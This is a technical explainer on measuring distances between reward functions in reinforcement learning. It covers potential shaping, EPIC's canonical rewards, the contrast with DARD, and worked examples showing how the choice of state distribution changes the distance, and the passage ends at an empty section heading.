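# How the choice of state distribution affects distances between reward functions: EPIC and DARD

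## Why compare reward functions directly, and what must be ignored?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step the agent takes. The reward function for a board game is short, but few people could write one for good driving, so researchers often learn it from human data instead. They then need to know how close the learned function is to the one they wanted, or to one learned from different data.

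Two reward functions can differ in almost every value and still make the same behaviour optimal, so subtracting one's values from the other's is a poor way to compare them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that ignores such harmless differences. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis et al., 2022) modified EPIC into the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which also uses a model of how the environment responds to actions. Both methods average rewards over distributions that the user has to choose, and the distance can change with that choice.

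### States, actions and rewards

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and dynamics. The dynamics give the probability T(s' | s, a) of arriving in state s' after taking action a in state s. A triple (s, a, s') is called a transition, and it is impossible if the dynamics never lead from s to s' under a, for example if a robot would have to cross a room in one step. The reward function R(s, a, s') has a value for every transition, even the impossible ones.

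A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

g = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Gleave and colleagues mostly assume that γ is below 1 and that trajectories never end.

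Researchers learn rewards from several kinds of data. If people can score individual steps, a model can fit those scores by regression. People usually find it easier to say which of two trajectories they prefer. For such data, the standard Bradley–Terry model sets the probability of preferring trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 at 1/(1 + e^−(g₁ − g₂)), where g₁ and g₂ are the trajectories' returns. The learning algorithm adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices likely. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses this model with simulated preferences to learn rewards for lockdown rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's demonstrations and looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

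None of these data sources singles out one reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that no amount of preference data can separate two rewards that produce the same preferences over trajectories. Demonstrations have the same limit. There is also little reason to expect a learned model to be right about out-of-distribution transitions, meaning those unlike the ones in its training data.

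### Training a policy as a test

The usual way to judge a learned reward is to train a policy on it, run the policy, and score its behaviour under the true reward. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It is slow even on toy problems. In their PointMass task, where the agent only moves back and forth along a line, training one policy took just over 16 minutes, so testing five rewards with three training runs each would take about four hours. The method can also be unsafe. Wulfe and colleagues note that in driving or medicine, running an experimental policy is often unacceptable.

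Judging a learned reward by the policy trained on it can also mislead in both directions. The reward may be right while the training algorithm fails to find a good policy for it, and the tester then blames the reward for the optimiser's failure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a precise version of this for language models. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the starting policy produces, policy-gradient training improves the true reward only slowly. An accurate reward model can still do this, so with a fixed amount of training, a less accurate one may produce a better policy.

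A wrong reward can also produce good behaviour in a test. Suppose an agent can reach states A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks A first but C above B. In the test environment, the agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favoured state. Gleave and colleagues use this example to argue that good behaviour in one environment is weak evidence that a reward is correct, since many wrong rewards lead to the same behaviour there.

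The problem also appeared in an experiment with a maze task called PointMaze. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a reward and a policy together. The policies from this joint training earned true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same two learned rewards, in the same maze, earned −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were apparently adequate on the transitions that the original policies took and poor elsewhere.

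A flawed reward can cause failures in the test environment that the success rate doesn't reveal. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open a particular drawer, using as its reward Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed the task and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they repeated the training with the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. The fault was therefore in the learned reward rather than in the optimiser.

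Comparing reward functions directly avoids the training step. This is straightforward in a benchmark, where the true reward is known. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for instance, rank 500 trajectories by the learned reward and by the true one and measure how well the rankings agree. Outside benchmarks, the true reward is rarely available. Gleave and colleagues suggest using distances to cluster learned rewards, reasoning that a result several methods reach separately is more likely to be correct. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with the true reward, because methods that share a flaw would also produce matching results.

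### Potential shaping

A direct comparison has to know which differences to ignore. The most important is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward:

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Engineers add potential shaping to speed up learning, for example by giving higher potential to states nearer the goal, so that the agent gets some signal before it first reaches the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

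The proof is a telescoping sum. Over the first T steps of a trajectory, shaping adds this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and the other intermediate terms cancel in the same way, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the policies keep the same ranking.

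Bonuses that do not come from a potential can change which policies are optimal. An agent that earns a point for each step towards the goal, and loses nothing for steps away from it, can keep earning points by walking in circles. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward design to such bonuses. With a potential and no discounting, the bonuses around any loop sum to zero. If nothing is known about the dynamics, potential shaping is the only addition guaranteed to preserve optimal policies. For any other added term, there is some reward and some set of dynamics for which no policy is optimal both before and after the term is added.

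Multiplying a reward by a positive number is harmless too, because it multiplies every return by that number. Gleave and colleagues put the two together and call R_A and R_B equivalent if, for some λ > 0 and some bounded Φ,

R_B(s, a, s') = λR_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every transition. Adding a constant c to every reward needs no separate rule, since raising Φ everywhere by c/(γ − 1) has the same effect. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics and whatever the starting states.

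That last condition is demanding and open to dispute. Once the dynamics are fixed, many more changes become harmless. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, raising the reward for one outcome by 5 and lowering it for the other by 5 leaves every expected return unchanged. Skalse and colleagues call this S'-redistribution. It includes any change to the reward on impossible transitions, since the agent never collects those rewards. *STARC* (2023), which sets out a more general family of reward distances, requires a comparison to ignore both S'-redistribution and shaping. It notes that EPIC and DARD standardise only the shaping.

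The right requirement depends on what the reward is for. Gleave and colleagues give the example of two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a grid of nine cells. If moves always succeed, the two have the same optimal policy. If the agent may slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour along the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4, while the best policy under Path does not. Someone who will only use the reward on a grid without slipping can treat Path and Cliff as the same. EPIC's notion of equivalence suits someone who expects the floor to change and so needs to distinguish them.

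### Pseudometrics and the Pearson distance

A distance between rewards should be zero for equivalent rewards, even when their values differ. Such a distance is a pseudometric, which means that it is symmetric and satisfies d(x, x) = 0 and the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A metric has these properties too, but only identical functions have distance zero. If evaluating the true reward takes a lot of resources, researchers can build one stand-in that lies within ε of it. By the triangle inequality, the distance from any learned reward to the true one is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus ε.

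EPIC and DARD both finish with the Pearson distance. Draw transitions at random, record the two rewards on each as X and Y, and let ρ be the Pearson correlation between them. The distance is

D(X, Y) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 when the rewards rise and fall in perfect proportion, 1 when one is the mirror image of the other, and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, so a value of 0.7 is a bad result and not a middling one. There is a simple reading of the formula. Shift and scale X and Y so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared difference between them is then 2(1 − ρ), and D is half the square root of that. The standardisation explains why adding a constant to either reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves D unchanged. (The distance has no value if one of the rewards is constant over the sampled transitions.)

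A corridor of three cells, with discount factor γ = 0.5, illustrates shaping. The agent moves to a neighbouring cell at each step and earns 1 for entering cell 3. Cell 2 has a potential of 2, and the other cells have a potential of 0.

| Move | R | 10R + 3 | R with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 → 3 | 1 | 13 | −1 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance from R | 0 | 13.1 | 3.2 |
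| Pearson distance from R | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

The only real decision is in cell 2, and stepping right is best under all three rewards. Euclidean distance still places both altered rewards away from R, with the rescaled one furthest. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) rejects Euclidean distance because it separates rewards that lead to the same behaviour. The Pearson distance ignores the rescaling but puts the shaped reward at 0.82, further away than an unrelated reward would be on average. Shaping can also make unrelated rewards look similar, because their correlation approaches 1 when the same very large potential is added to both. The shaping therefore has to be removed before the correlation is computed.

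### Two jobs for a distribution

An algorithm can remove shaping without knowing Φ by subtracting averages. The average shaped reward over many transitions that leave state s contains −Φ(s), so subtracting this average from the shaped reward cancels that term. EPIC draws the states for these averages from a state distribution D_S and the actions from an action distribution D_A. It draws the states before and after a step independently. In the corridor, independent draws give nine pairs of cells, but the agent can make only four of those moves. A reward model trained on walks in the corridor would have no data on the other five, which include the jump from cell 1 to cell 3.

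The correlation also needs a distribution, the coverage distribution D, which determines the transitions on which the two rewards are compared. D is a joint distribution over s, a and s', usually taken from recorded behaviour. The result can depend on this choice. For example, the Pearson distance between R and its shaped version is 0 if D covers only the two moves out of cell 2, but 1 if it covers only the two rightward moves. Once the averages have removed the shaping, these two rewards are identical and coverage no longer matters for them, but it still matters for rewards that really differ. A disagreement on transitions outside D has no direct effect on the correlation. Gleave and colleagues accept this limit and add that it applies to any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the policy-training test.

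EPIC's definition allows the distributions used for averaging, D_S and D_A, to be chosen separately from D, the distribution of transitions on which the rewards are compared. In practice, researchers often take all three from the same recorded data, as Gleave and colleagues did in PointMaze. Changing the dataset then changes both the averages and the transitions used for the comparison.

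## How does EPIC remove shaping by subtracting averages?

EPIC corrects the reward for each transition using the average reward for leaving the state before the step and the average for leaving the state after it. Gleave and colleagues call the result the canonically shaped reward, or canonical reward for short, and define it as

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

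Lower-case letters stand for the transition under correction and capital letters for random draws. S and S' come independently from the state distribution D_S, A comes from the action distribution D_A, and E is the average over these draws. The four terms do the following work:

- R(s, a, s') is the original reward. If someone has shaped it, it contains −Φ(s) and γΦ(s').
- −E[R(s, A, S')] subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which removes the potential of s.
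- γE[R(s', A, S')] adds the discounted average reward for leaving s'. This average contains −Φ(s'), so adding it removes the potential of s'.
- −γE[R(S, A, S')] subtracts a discounted average over all starting states. It is a single number, the same for every transition, and it centres the result.

### Carrying a shaped reward through the formula

Let R' be R plus γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Replacing R with R' in the formula gives the same four terms, plus some terms in Φ.

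| Term in C(R') | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R'(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γE[R'(s', A, S')] | γ²E[Φ(S')] − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R'(s, A, S')] | −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s) |
| −γE[R'(S, A, S')] | −γ²E[Φ(S')] + γE[Φ(S)] |

Down the right-hand column, γΦ(s') cancels −γΦ(s'), −Φ(s) cancels Φ(s), and the two terms in γ² cancel each other. This leaves

C(R') − C(R) = γ(E[Φ(S)] − E[Φ(S')])

S and S' have the same distribution, so the two expectations cancel. The canonical rewards of R and R' are therefore identical for any Φ, D_S and D_A.

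S and S' must share a distribution for the two canonicalized rewards to be exactly equal. If their distributions differed, the rewards would differ by the same constant on every transition, which doesn't change the Pearson distance. For the same reason, Gleave and colleagues leave out the term −γE[R(S, A, S')] when they estimate EPIC from samples.

The cancellation depends on S' having the same distribution whichever state the agent leaves. If next states came from the environment's dynamics, E[Φ(S')] would differ between transitions out of s and transitions out of s', and the leftover would vary from transition to transition. EPIC avoids this by drawing next states independently of the preceding state, which is why its averages include impossible transitions.

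The user also has to know the discount factor. If an engineer shaped the reward with a discount of γ₁ but the formula uses γ, a term (γ₁ − γ)Φ(s') remains, and it is not constant.

The three-cell corridor, with γ = 0.5, gives a small check. R is 1 for every pair of cells that ends in cell 3, including pairs the agent cannot make, and 0 otherwise. The shaped reward uses a potential of 2 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. Let D_S be uniform; actions play no part in either reward. Under R, the average reward for leaving any cell is 1/3. Under the shaped reward, it is 2/3 for cells 1 and 3 and −4/3 for cell 2, which makes 0 overall. For the move from cell 2 to cell 3, the formula gives

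R: 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 − 1/3 − 0.5 × 1/3 = 2/3

R with shaping: −1 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 4/3 − 0.5 × 0 = 2/3

The other three possible moves come to −1/3 under both rewards. This correction reduces the Pearson distance between the two rewards from 0.82 to 0.

### The canonical reward is itself a shaped reward

Write m(x) for E[R(x, A, S')], the average reward for leaving state x, and M for the average of m over D_S. The formula becomes

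C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

EPIC removes unknown shaping by adding its own shaping, with m as the potential. Subtracting the constant γM is also shaping when γ is below 1. C(R) is therefore equivalent to R and has the same optimal policies under any dynamics.

In conference slides, Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical reward as the shaped and shifted version of R whose mean reward for leaving any state is zero. In the corridor, for instance, the canonical rewards for going from cell 2 to cells 1, 2 and 3 are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, which sum to zero. Applying the formula again changes nothing, because every average it uses is then zero.

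The potential also has a meaning in reinforcement learning. Imagine an environment in which every action sends the agent to a fresh state drawn from D_S, and a policy that draws its actions from D_A. The expected return from state x is then

V(x) = m(x) + γM/(1 − γ)

and the canonical reward is exactly R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s). *STARC* uses the same expression with the value function of an ordinary policy, and points out that the environment used to compute V need not be the one in which the agent will act. EPIC's averages amount to choosing an environment where the agent teleports at every step. This choice makes V easy to compute, since it takes only averages of single rewards and no simulation of long trajectories.

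A different D_S gives a different m, and so a different canonical reward. The two canonical rewards are both shaped versions of R, so they differ only by shaping. The same is true of D_A. The choice of distributions therefore doesn't affect which policies are optimal, but it can change the distance between two rewards that are not equivalent, because shaping can change the Pearson distance.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proposes another way to pick one representative from each family of shaped rewards. It treats potential shaping as analogous to a gradient in physics, defines a corresponding divergence, and picks the reward whose divergence is zero.

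### From canonical rewards to a distance

The EPIC distance between R_A and R_B is the Pearson distance between their canonical rewards on transitions drawn from the coverage distribution D:

D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) = D_ρ(C(R_A)(S, A, S'), C(R_B)(S, A, S')), with (S, A, S') drawn from D

where D_ρ is the Pearson distance. The letters S, A and S' appear in this definition and in the formula for C, but they have different distributions in the two places, as Wulfe and colleagues point out. In the averages, the three are independent. In the correlation they come together as one transition, so if D consists of recorded behaviour, S' is a state that the agent actually reached from S.

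| Distribution | What it supplies | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| D_S | States before and after a step, drawn independently, for the averages | Adds further shaping to each canonical reward |
| D_A | Actions for the averages | Adds further shaping to each canonical reward |
| D | Whole transitions for the correlation | Changes where the two canonical rewards are compared |

Shaping either reward leaves its canonical reward unchanged. Multiplying a reward by a positive λ multiplies its canonical reward by λ, because averages are linear, and the Pearson distance does not depend on this factor. Replacing R_A or R_B with an equivalent reward therefore never changes the EPIC distance. EPIC is also a pseudometric, because the Pearson distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

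Conversely, two rewards at distance zero are equivalent if D gives every transition some probability. In that case, one canonical reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant on every transition. Each canonical reward is a shaped version of its original, so the original rewards are equivalent. If D leaves out some transitions, rewards that are not equivalent can also have distance zero.

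*STARC* argues against choosing D separately from the other two distributions. It defines EPIC with S, A and S' drawn independently in the correlation as well as in the averages, and states that separate distributions break some theoretical results, including a geometric formula for the distance. When both steps use the same distributions, every canonical reward has mean zero, and ρ is the cosine of the angle θ between the two canonical rewards, treated as vectors weighted by probability. EPIC then equals sin(θ/2), which is half the straight-line distance between the vectors after each is scaled to length 1.

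With a separate D, the mean of the canonical reward need not be zero. In the corridor, it is 0 over all nine pairs of cells but −1/12 over the four possible moves. The Pearson correlation subtracts the mean, so the distance is still well defined and unaffected by shaping and scale. The geometric formula requires the canonical rewards to be centred under D first.

### Searching for the potential instead

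Gleave and colleagues tested two baselines that ignore shaping without subtracting averages. One of them, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), searches for the rescaled and shaped version of one reward that lies closest to the other. It then divides the remaining distance by the distance that an all-zero reward would leave. A computer can find the minimum exactly on a small grid. For larger problems, the team represented Φ with a neural network and adjusted it by gradient descent.

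NPEC's search often stopped short of the minimum. In the PointMass task, NPEC estimated the distance between a sparse reward and a shaped version of it as 0.58, although the true distance is 0. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001. NPEC also took over eight hours for 25 comparisons and gave 95% confidence intervals up to 0.32 wide. A quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds, and its widest interval was 0.023.

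Episode Return Correlation (ERC) correlates two reward functions' returns over whole trajectories. Over an infinite discounted trajectory, shaping contributes only −Φ(s₀) to the return, where s₀ is the starting state. If every trajectory starts in the same state, this term is constant and doesn't affect the correlation. In PointMass, where starting states are random, the ERC distance between the same equivalent pair was 0.56. A large enough potential on the starting states can push the ERC distance towards 0 or 1 regardless of the underlying rewards. EPIC avoids this problem because it removes the potential from each transition separately.

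### Four rewards on a small grid

Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC on a 3×3 grid, where they could compute the distances exactly. The agent can move to an adjacent cell or stay put. They made D_S uniform over the cells and D_A uniform over the actions. For D, they gave every combination of cell and action equal probability and used the grid's deterministic rules to find the next cell.

The Dense reward is a rescaled and shaped version of the Sparse reward, so the EPIC distance between them is 0, even though they look quite different when drawn on the grid.

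The other two are Path and Cliff, which share an optimal policy only if the agent cannot slip. An agent that cannot slip avoids Cliff's penalty for a fall by not stepping over the edge, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect its route. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

On a slippery grid, the size of the penalties matters. If the only penalties were 4 for a fall and 1 for the detour, the detour would be worthwhile once the chance of falling exceeded one in four. Path gives the agent no such reason to leave the middle row.

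EPIC distinguishes Path from Cliff without simulating slipping. D includes every action in every cell, so steps over the edge count in the correlation even though no good policy would take them. The calculation uses no slipping probability, so the figure of 0.27 doesn't measure how slippery the floor must be before the two policies diverge.

### Why EPIC ignores the dynamics

Gleave and colleagues deliberately left the dynamics and the distribution of starting states out of the formula for the canonical reward. A transition that is impossible in the training environment may become possible where the agent is deployed, and a reward function that assigns it the wrong value could then cause bad behaviour.

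Suppose we change one value of R in the corridor, so that staying in cell 3 earns 0 instead of 1. The agent has to move at every step, so the two rewards agree on everything it can do. With D_S uniform over the cells and D uniform over the four possible moves, the EPIC distance between them is still about 0.20, because the altered value enters the averages. Now suppose the corridor is rebuilt so that the agent can stand still. Under R, it should stop in cell 3 and collect 1 at every step. Under the altered reward, it should move back and forth between cells 2 and 3 and collect 1 at every other step. The EPIC distance reflects this difference, which no test in the original corridor could have revealed.

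Wulfe and colleagues, who later designed a distance that does use the dynamics, accept part of this argument. They grant that one could justifiably regard two rewards as different even if they differ only on transitions outside the training distribution. But they object that learned rewards are unreliable on such transitions, so a disagreement between two models there may mean very little. They also expect the dynamics of many physical environments to change little between training and deployment.

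*STARC* also challenges the argument by pointing out that if the agent will be deployed in a different environment, the user can compute the distance with that environment's dynamics. This works when the user knows the deployment environment or can sample from it. Someone who publishes a reward model for others may be able to do neither, and EPIC's independence from the dynamics is most useful then.

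Even then, the argument applies to only some impossible transitions. Gleave and colleagues took rewards learned in one version of the PointMaze task and tested them in another where the wall had moved. A step through the old wall's position is impossible in the first maze but possible in the second, so its reward matters, whereas a jump from one end of the maze to the other is impossible in both. EPIC's averages include both kinds of transition and weight them by how often their states and actions occur in D_S and D_A, not by how likely the transitions are to become possible.

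In practice, EPIC can also depend on the dynamics, although they don't appear in its formula. When D_S and D_A come from recorded behaviour, moving a wall changes which states the policy reaches, and therefore the averages, even if the reward function stays the same.

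## If every state distribution removes shaping, why does the choice matter?

Two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have an EPIC distance of 0 under every state distribution D_S. For many other pairs, changing D_S changes the distance, even if the rewards, the dynamics and the transitions being compared stay the same. Both facts hold because EPIC uses m(x), the average reward for leaving state x, as a potential.

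Replacing one D_S with another changes m(x) by δ(x), so the canonical reward changes by γδ(s') − δ(s), plus a constant. This change is only more shaping, but δ differs between rewards because m is an average of each reward's own values.

Suppose that R_B is equivalent to R_A, with scale λ and potential Φ. Averaging over actions and next states gives

m_B(x) = λm_A(x) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(x)

A new D_S changes m_A(x) by δ_A(x). It also changes E[Φ(S')] by the same amount for every x and leaves Φ(x) unchanged. So if the rewards are equivalent, δ_B is λδ_A plus a constant, and the canonical reward of R_B is still λ times that of R_A. Otherwise, δ_A and δ_B need not be related this way, and the canonical rewards can move closer together or further apart.

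Shaping cancels along a trajectory, but the Pearson correlation treats each transition as a separate data point. A bonus for entering a state and the matching penalty for leaving it therefore count as two deviations instead of canceling.

### Rewards for which D_S has no effect

Some pairs of rewards are unaffected by D_S even though they aren't equivalent. Suppose a reward is the sum of a term f(s, a) and a term g(s'). The average reward for leaving x is then

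m(x) = E[f(x, A)] + E[g(S')]

D_S appears only in the second term, which is the same for every x. Changing D_S therefore shifts the canonical reward by a constant, which does not affect the Pearson distance.

A reward that depends only on the state the agent arrives in has this form, and its canonical reward is R(s') − E[R(S')]. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this simplification to compare a true reward for reaching a goal with a reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The paper computes EPIC with a uniform distribution over states in its toy environments and with the states an expert policy visits in its humanoid tasks. Because both rewards depend only on s', this choice can affect the distance only by changing the states used to compute the correlation between them.

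A reward that depends only on the current state also has this form. Its canonical reward is γR(s') − γE[R(S)]. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) uses a true reward of this kind in one environment, where the agent starts in one corner of a small room and earns 10 for reaching another corner. D_S can affect the distance between this true reward and a learned reward only through the learned reward's averages.

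D_S matters only if the value of arriving in a state depends on where the agent came from. A neural network that takes both s and s' as inputs can produce this dependence by accident, especially for state pairs that never occurred together in its training data.

### The effect of one altered value

Suppose we add λ to R on a single transition (x, u, x') and leave every other value alone. Proposition 4.3 in the EPIC paper gives the size of the resulting change in C(R) − R, the shaping that EPIC applies.

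That shaping consists of averages of R, so it is linear in R. The change is therefore the shaping that EPIC would apply to a reward worth λ on (x, u, x') and 0 elsewhere. For this reward, the three averages in EPIC's formula are:

- E[R(s', A, S')] is λD_A(u)D_S(x') if s' is x, and 0 otherwise.
- E[R(s, A, S')] is λD_A(u)D_S(x') if s is x, and 0 otherwise.
- E[R(S, A, S')] is λD_S(x)D_A(u)D_S(x') for every transition.

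Write h for λD_A(u)D_S(x'). Adding γ times the first average, subtracting the second and subtracting γ times the third gives four cases.

| Transition | Change in EPIC's shaping |
|---|---|
| Leaves x for another state | −h(1 + γD_S(x)) |
| Enters x from another state | h(γ − γD_S(x)) |
| Stays in x | −h(1 − γ + γD_S(x)) |
| Doesn't touch x | −hγD_S(x) |

The first row has the largest absolute value. No transition's shaping therefore moves by more than

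|λ|(1 + γD_S(x))D_A(u)D_S(x')

and transitions that leave x for another state reach this limit. (Gleave and colleagues write λ instead of |λ|, which is correct only when λ isn't negative.)

The alteration's effect on the EPIC distance is simpler than the shaping the proposition describes. Every row of the table contains the constant −hγD_S(x), which does not affect the correlation. The remaining terms are −h for leaving x, γh for entering it and −(1 − γ)h for staying there, which together are the shaping produced by a potential of h in state x. If the altered transition is impossible and D leaves it out, this potential is the alteration's only effect on the correlation. Its size, h, depends on D_S only through D_S(x'), the probability of the state where the jump ends. The rest of D_S can still affect the distance between the original and altered rewards through the values they share, unless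 R has the form f(s, a) + g(s').

### An impossible jump on a three-state line

Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line. At each step, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state, so there are seven possible transitions. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward R_A is 1 for arriving in state 3, including by staying there, and 0 otherwise. R_B is identical except that it is 4 for the impossible jump from 1 to 3. Neither reward depends on the action, so D_A has no effect. The coverage distribution D is uniform over the seven possible transitions, and R_A and R_B agree on all of them.

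First let D_S be uniform. Under R_A, the average reward for leaving any state is 1/3. Under R_B, it is 4/3 for state 1 and 1/3 for the other two, which makes 2/3 overall. The step from 1 to 2 has a reward of 0 under both functions, but its canonical rewards are

R_A: 0 + 0.9 × 1/3 − 1/3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = −0.33

R_B: 0 + 0.9 × 1/3 − 4/3 − 0.9 × 2/3 = −1.63

The difference is 1.3, which equals the limit in Proposition 4.3, 3 × (1 + 0.9 × 1/3) × 1/3. The table gives the canonical rewards for all seven transitions under the uniform D_S and under D_S = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), which rarely yields state 3.

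| Transition | R_A, uniform D_S | R_B, uniform D_S | R_A, state 3 rare | R_B, state 3 rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | −0.33 | −0.73 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| 1 → 2 | −0.33 | −1.63 | −0.10 | −0.52 |
| 2 → 1 | −0.33 | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 → 2 | −0.33 | −0.63 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 3 → 2 | −0.33 | −0.63 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| 3 → 3 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| EPIC distance | | 0.40 | | 0.16 |

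The reward for one impossible jump has changed the canonical reward of every transition that touches state 1. With the uniform D_S, R_B's values for the four transitions that don't touch state 1 are all 0.30 below R_A's, a constant shift with no effect of its own. The other three values shift by different amounts. The average reward for leaving state 1 is now high because it includes the jump. Stepping back from state 2 to state 1 therefore gets a canonical reward of 0.27, almost as much as the 0.37 for reaching state 3, while an ordinary step out of state 1 gets a large penalty.

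An agent would gain nothing from this. It would collect an extra 0.9 on entering state 1 and lose 1.0 on leaving at the next step, which the discount reduces to 0.9. The correlation doesn't cancel these two amounts, so it falls to 0.68.

When state 3 is rare in D_S, the jump enters the averages less often and the potential in state 1 drops from 1 to 0.3. R_A depends only on the state of arrival, so D_S affects the distance only through this potential. For any D_S on this line, with h = 3D_S(3), the correlation is

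ρ = (10 + 0.4h)/√(100 + 8h + 127h²)

The distance is 0 if D_S gives state 3 zero probability, and it approaches 0.59 as D_S puts nearly all its probability there. Any D_S that gives state 3 a probability of 0.10 produces a distance of 0.16, however it divides the rest between states 1 and 2. The distance also depends on the size of the reward for the impossible jump. If R_B assigned that jump a reward of 100, the distance under the uniform D_S would be 0.68, close to the 0.71 between uncorrelated rewards.

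### Are the two rewards really different?

If someone added a shortcut from 1 to 3, the two rewards would call for different behaviour. Under R_A, an agent in state 3 should stay there, for a return of 10. Under R_B, it should keep walking back to state 1 and taking the shortcut, for a return of about 12. Someone who thinks such a shortcut is likely has a reason to want a distance above 0.

That reason doesn't help us choose between 0.40 and 0.16. The shortcut is equally likely and has the same consequences under either D_S. The two distances differ only because one D_S draws state 3 more often than the other.

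*Calculus on MDPs* avoids the question by defining a reward only on a list of allowed transitions. A transition known to be impossible needs no reward, so R_A and R_B become the same function. The list can include transitions that are impossible in the current environment, as long as nobody has ruled them out in general. For example, a user could allow a step through a wall that might move but exclude teleportation. EPIC's averages cannot make this distinction. DARD reduces the problem by drawing next states from a transition model.

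### Changing D_S and changing D

D_S affects the canonical rewards and D determines which of their values enter the correlation, so we can change one and hold the other fixed.

| Coverage distribution D | Distance, uniform D_S | Distance, state 3 rare in D_S |
|---|---|---|
| The seven possible transitions | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| The four that don't touch state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine pairs of states | 0.39 | 0.35 |

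In the second row, the canonical reward of R_B still contains the potential in state 1, but no transition in D enters or leaves that state. The two canonical rewards differ by a constant on every transition in D, so the distance is 0 whatever D_S is. In the third row, D includes the jump, so the rewards differ directly on one of the data points and D_S affects the distance much less.

*STARC*'s version of EPIC uses the same distributions for the correlation as for the averages, so a user cannot change the averages alone. On the line, moving from the uniform D_S to the one that rarely draws state 3 lowers the distance from 0.39 to 0.30, partly because the jump gets less weight in the correlation.

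The same is true when D_S comes from recorded transitions. Suppose the recordings come from a walker that picks each available move with equal probability. Over a long walk, it makes the seven possible transitions equally often and spends 2/7 of its time in state 3. The EPIC distance between R_A and R_B is then 0.37.

Now suppose the recordings come from an expert that walks from 1 to 3 and stays there, for ten steps in all. State 3 makes up 80% of the states from which the expert acts, so under the expert's D_S the impossible jump distorts the averages more than in any case so far. The distance is still 0, because D contains only the expert's three kinds of transition. Both canonical rewards are low for 1 → 2 and equally high for 2 → 3 and 3 → 3, and two functions that each take two values in the same pattern have a correlation of 1, so comparing them over D doesn't reveal the distortion.

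*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* uses two coverage distributions roughly like these. One is uniform over feasible transitions, as in the first row of the table. The other comes from a nearly optimal policy, with some randomness added to widen its coverage.

### Broad support and its limits

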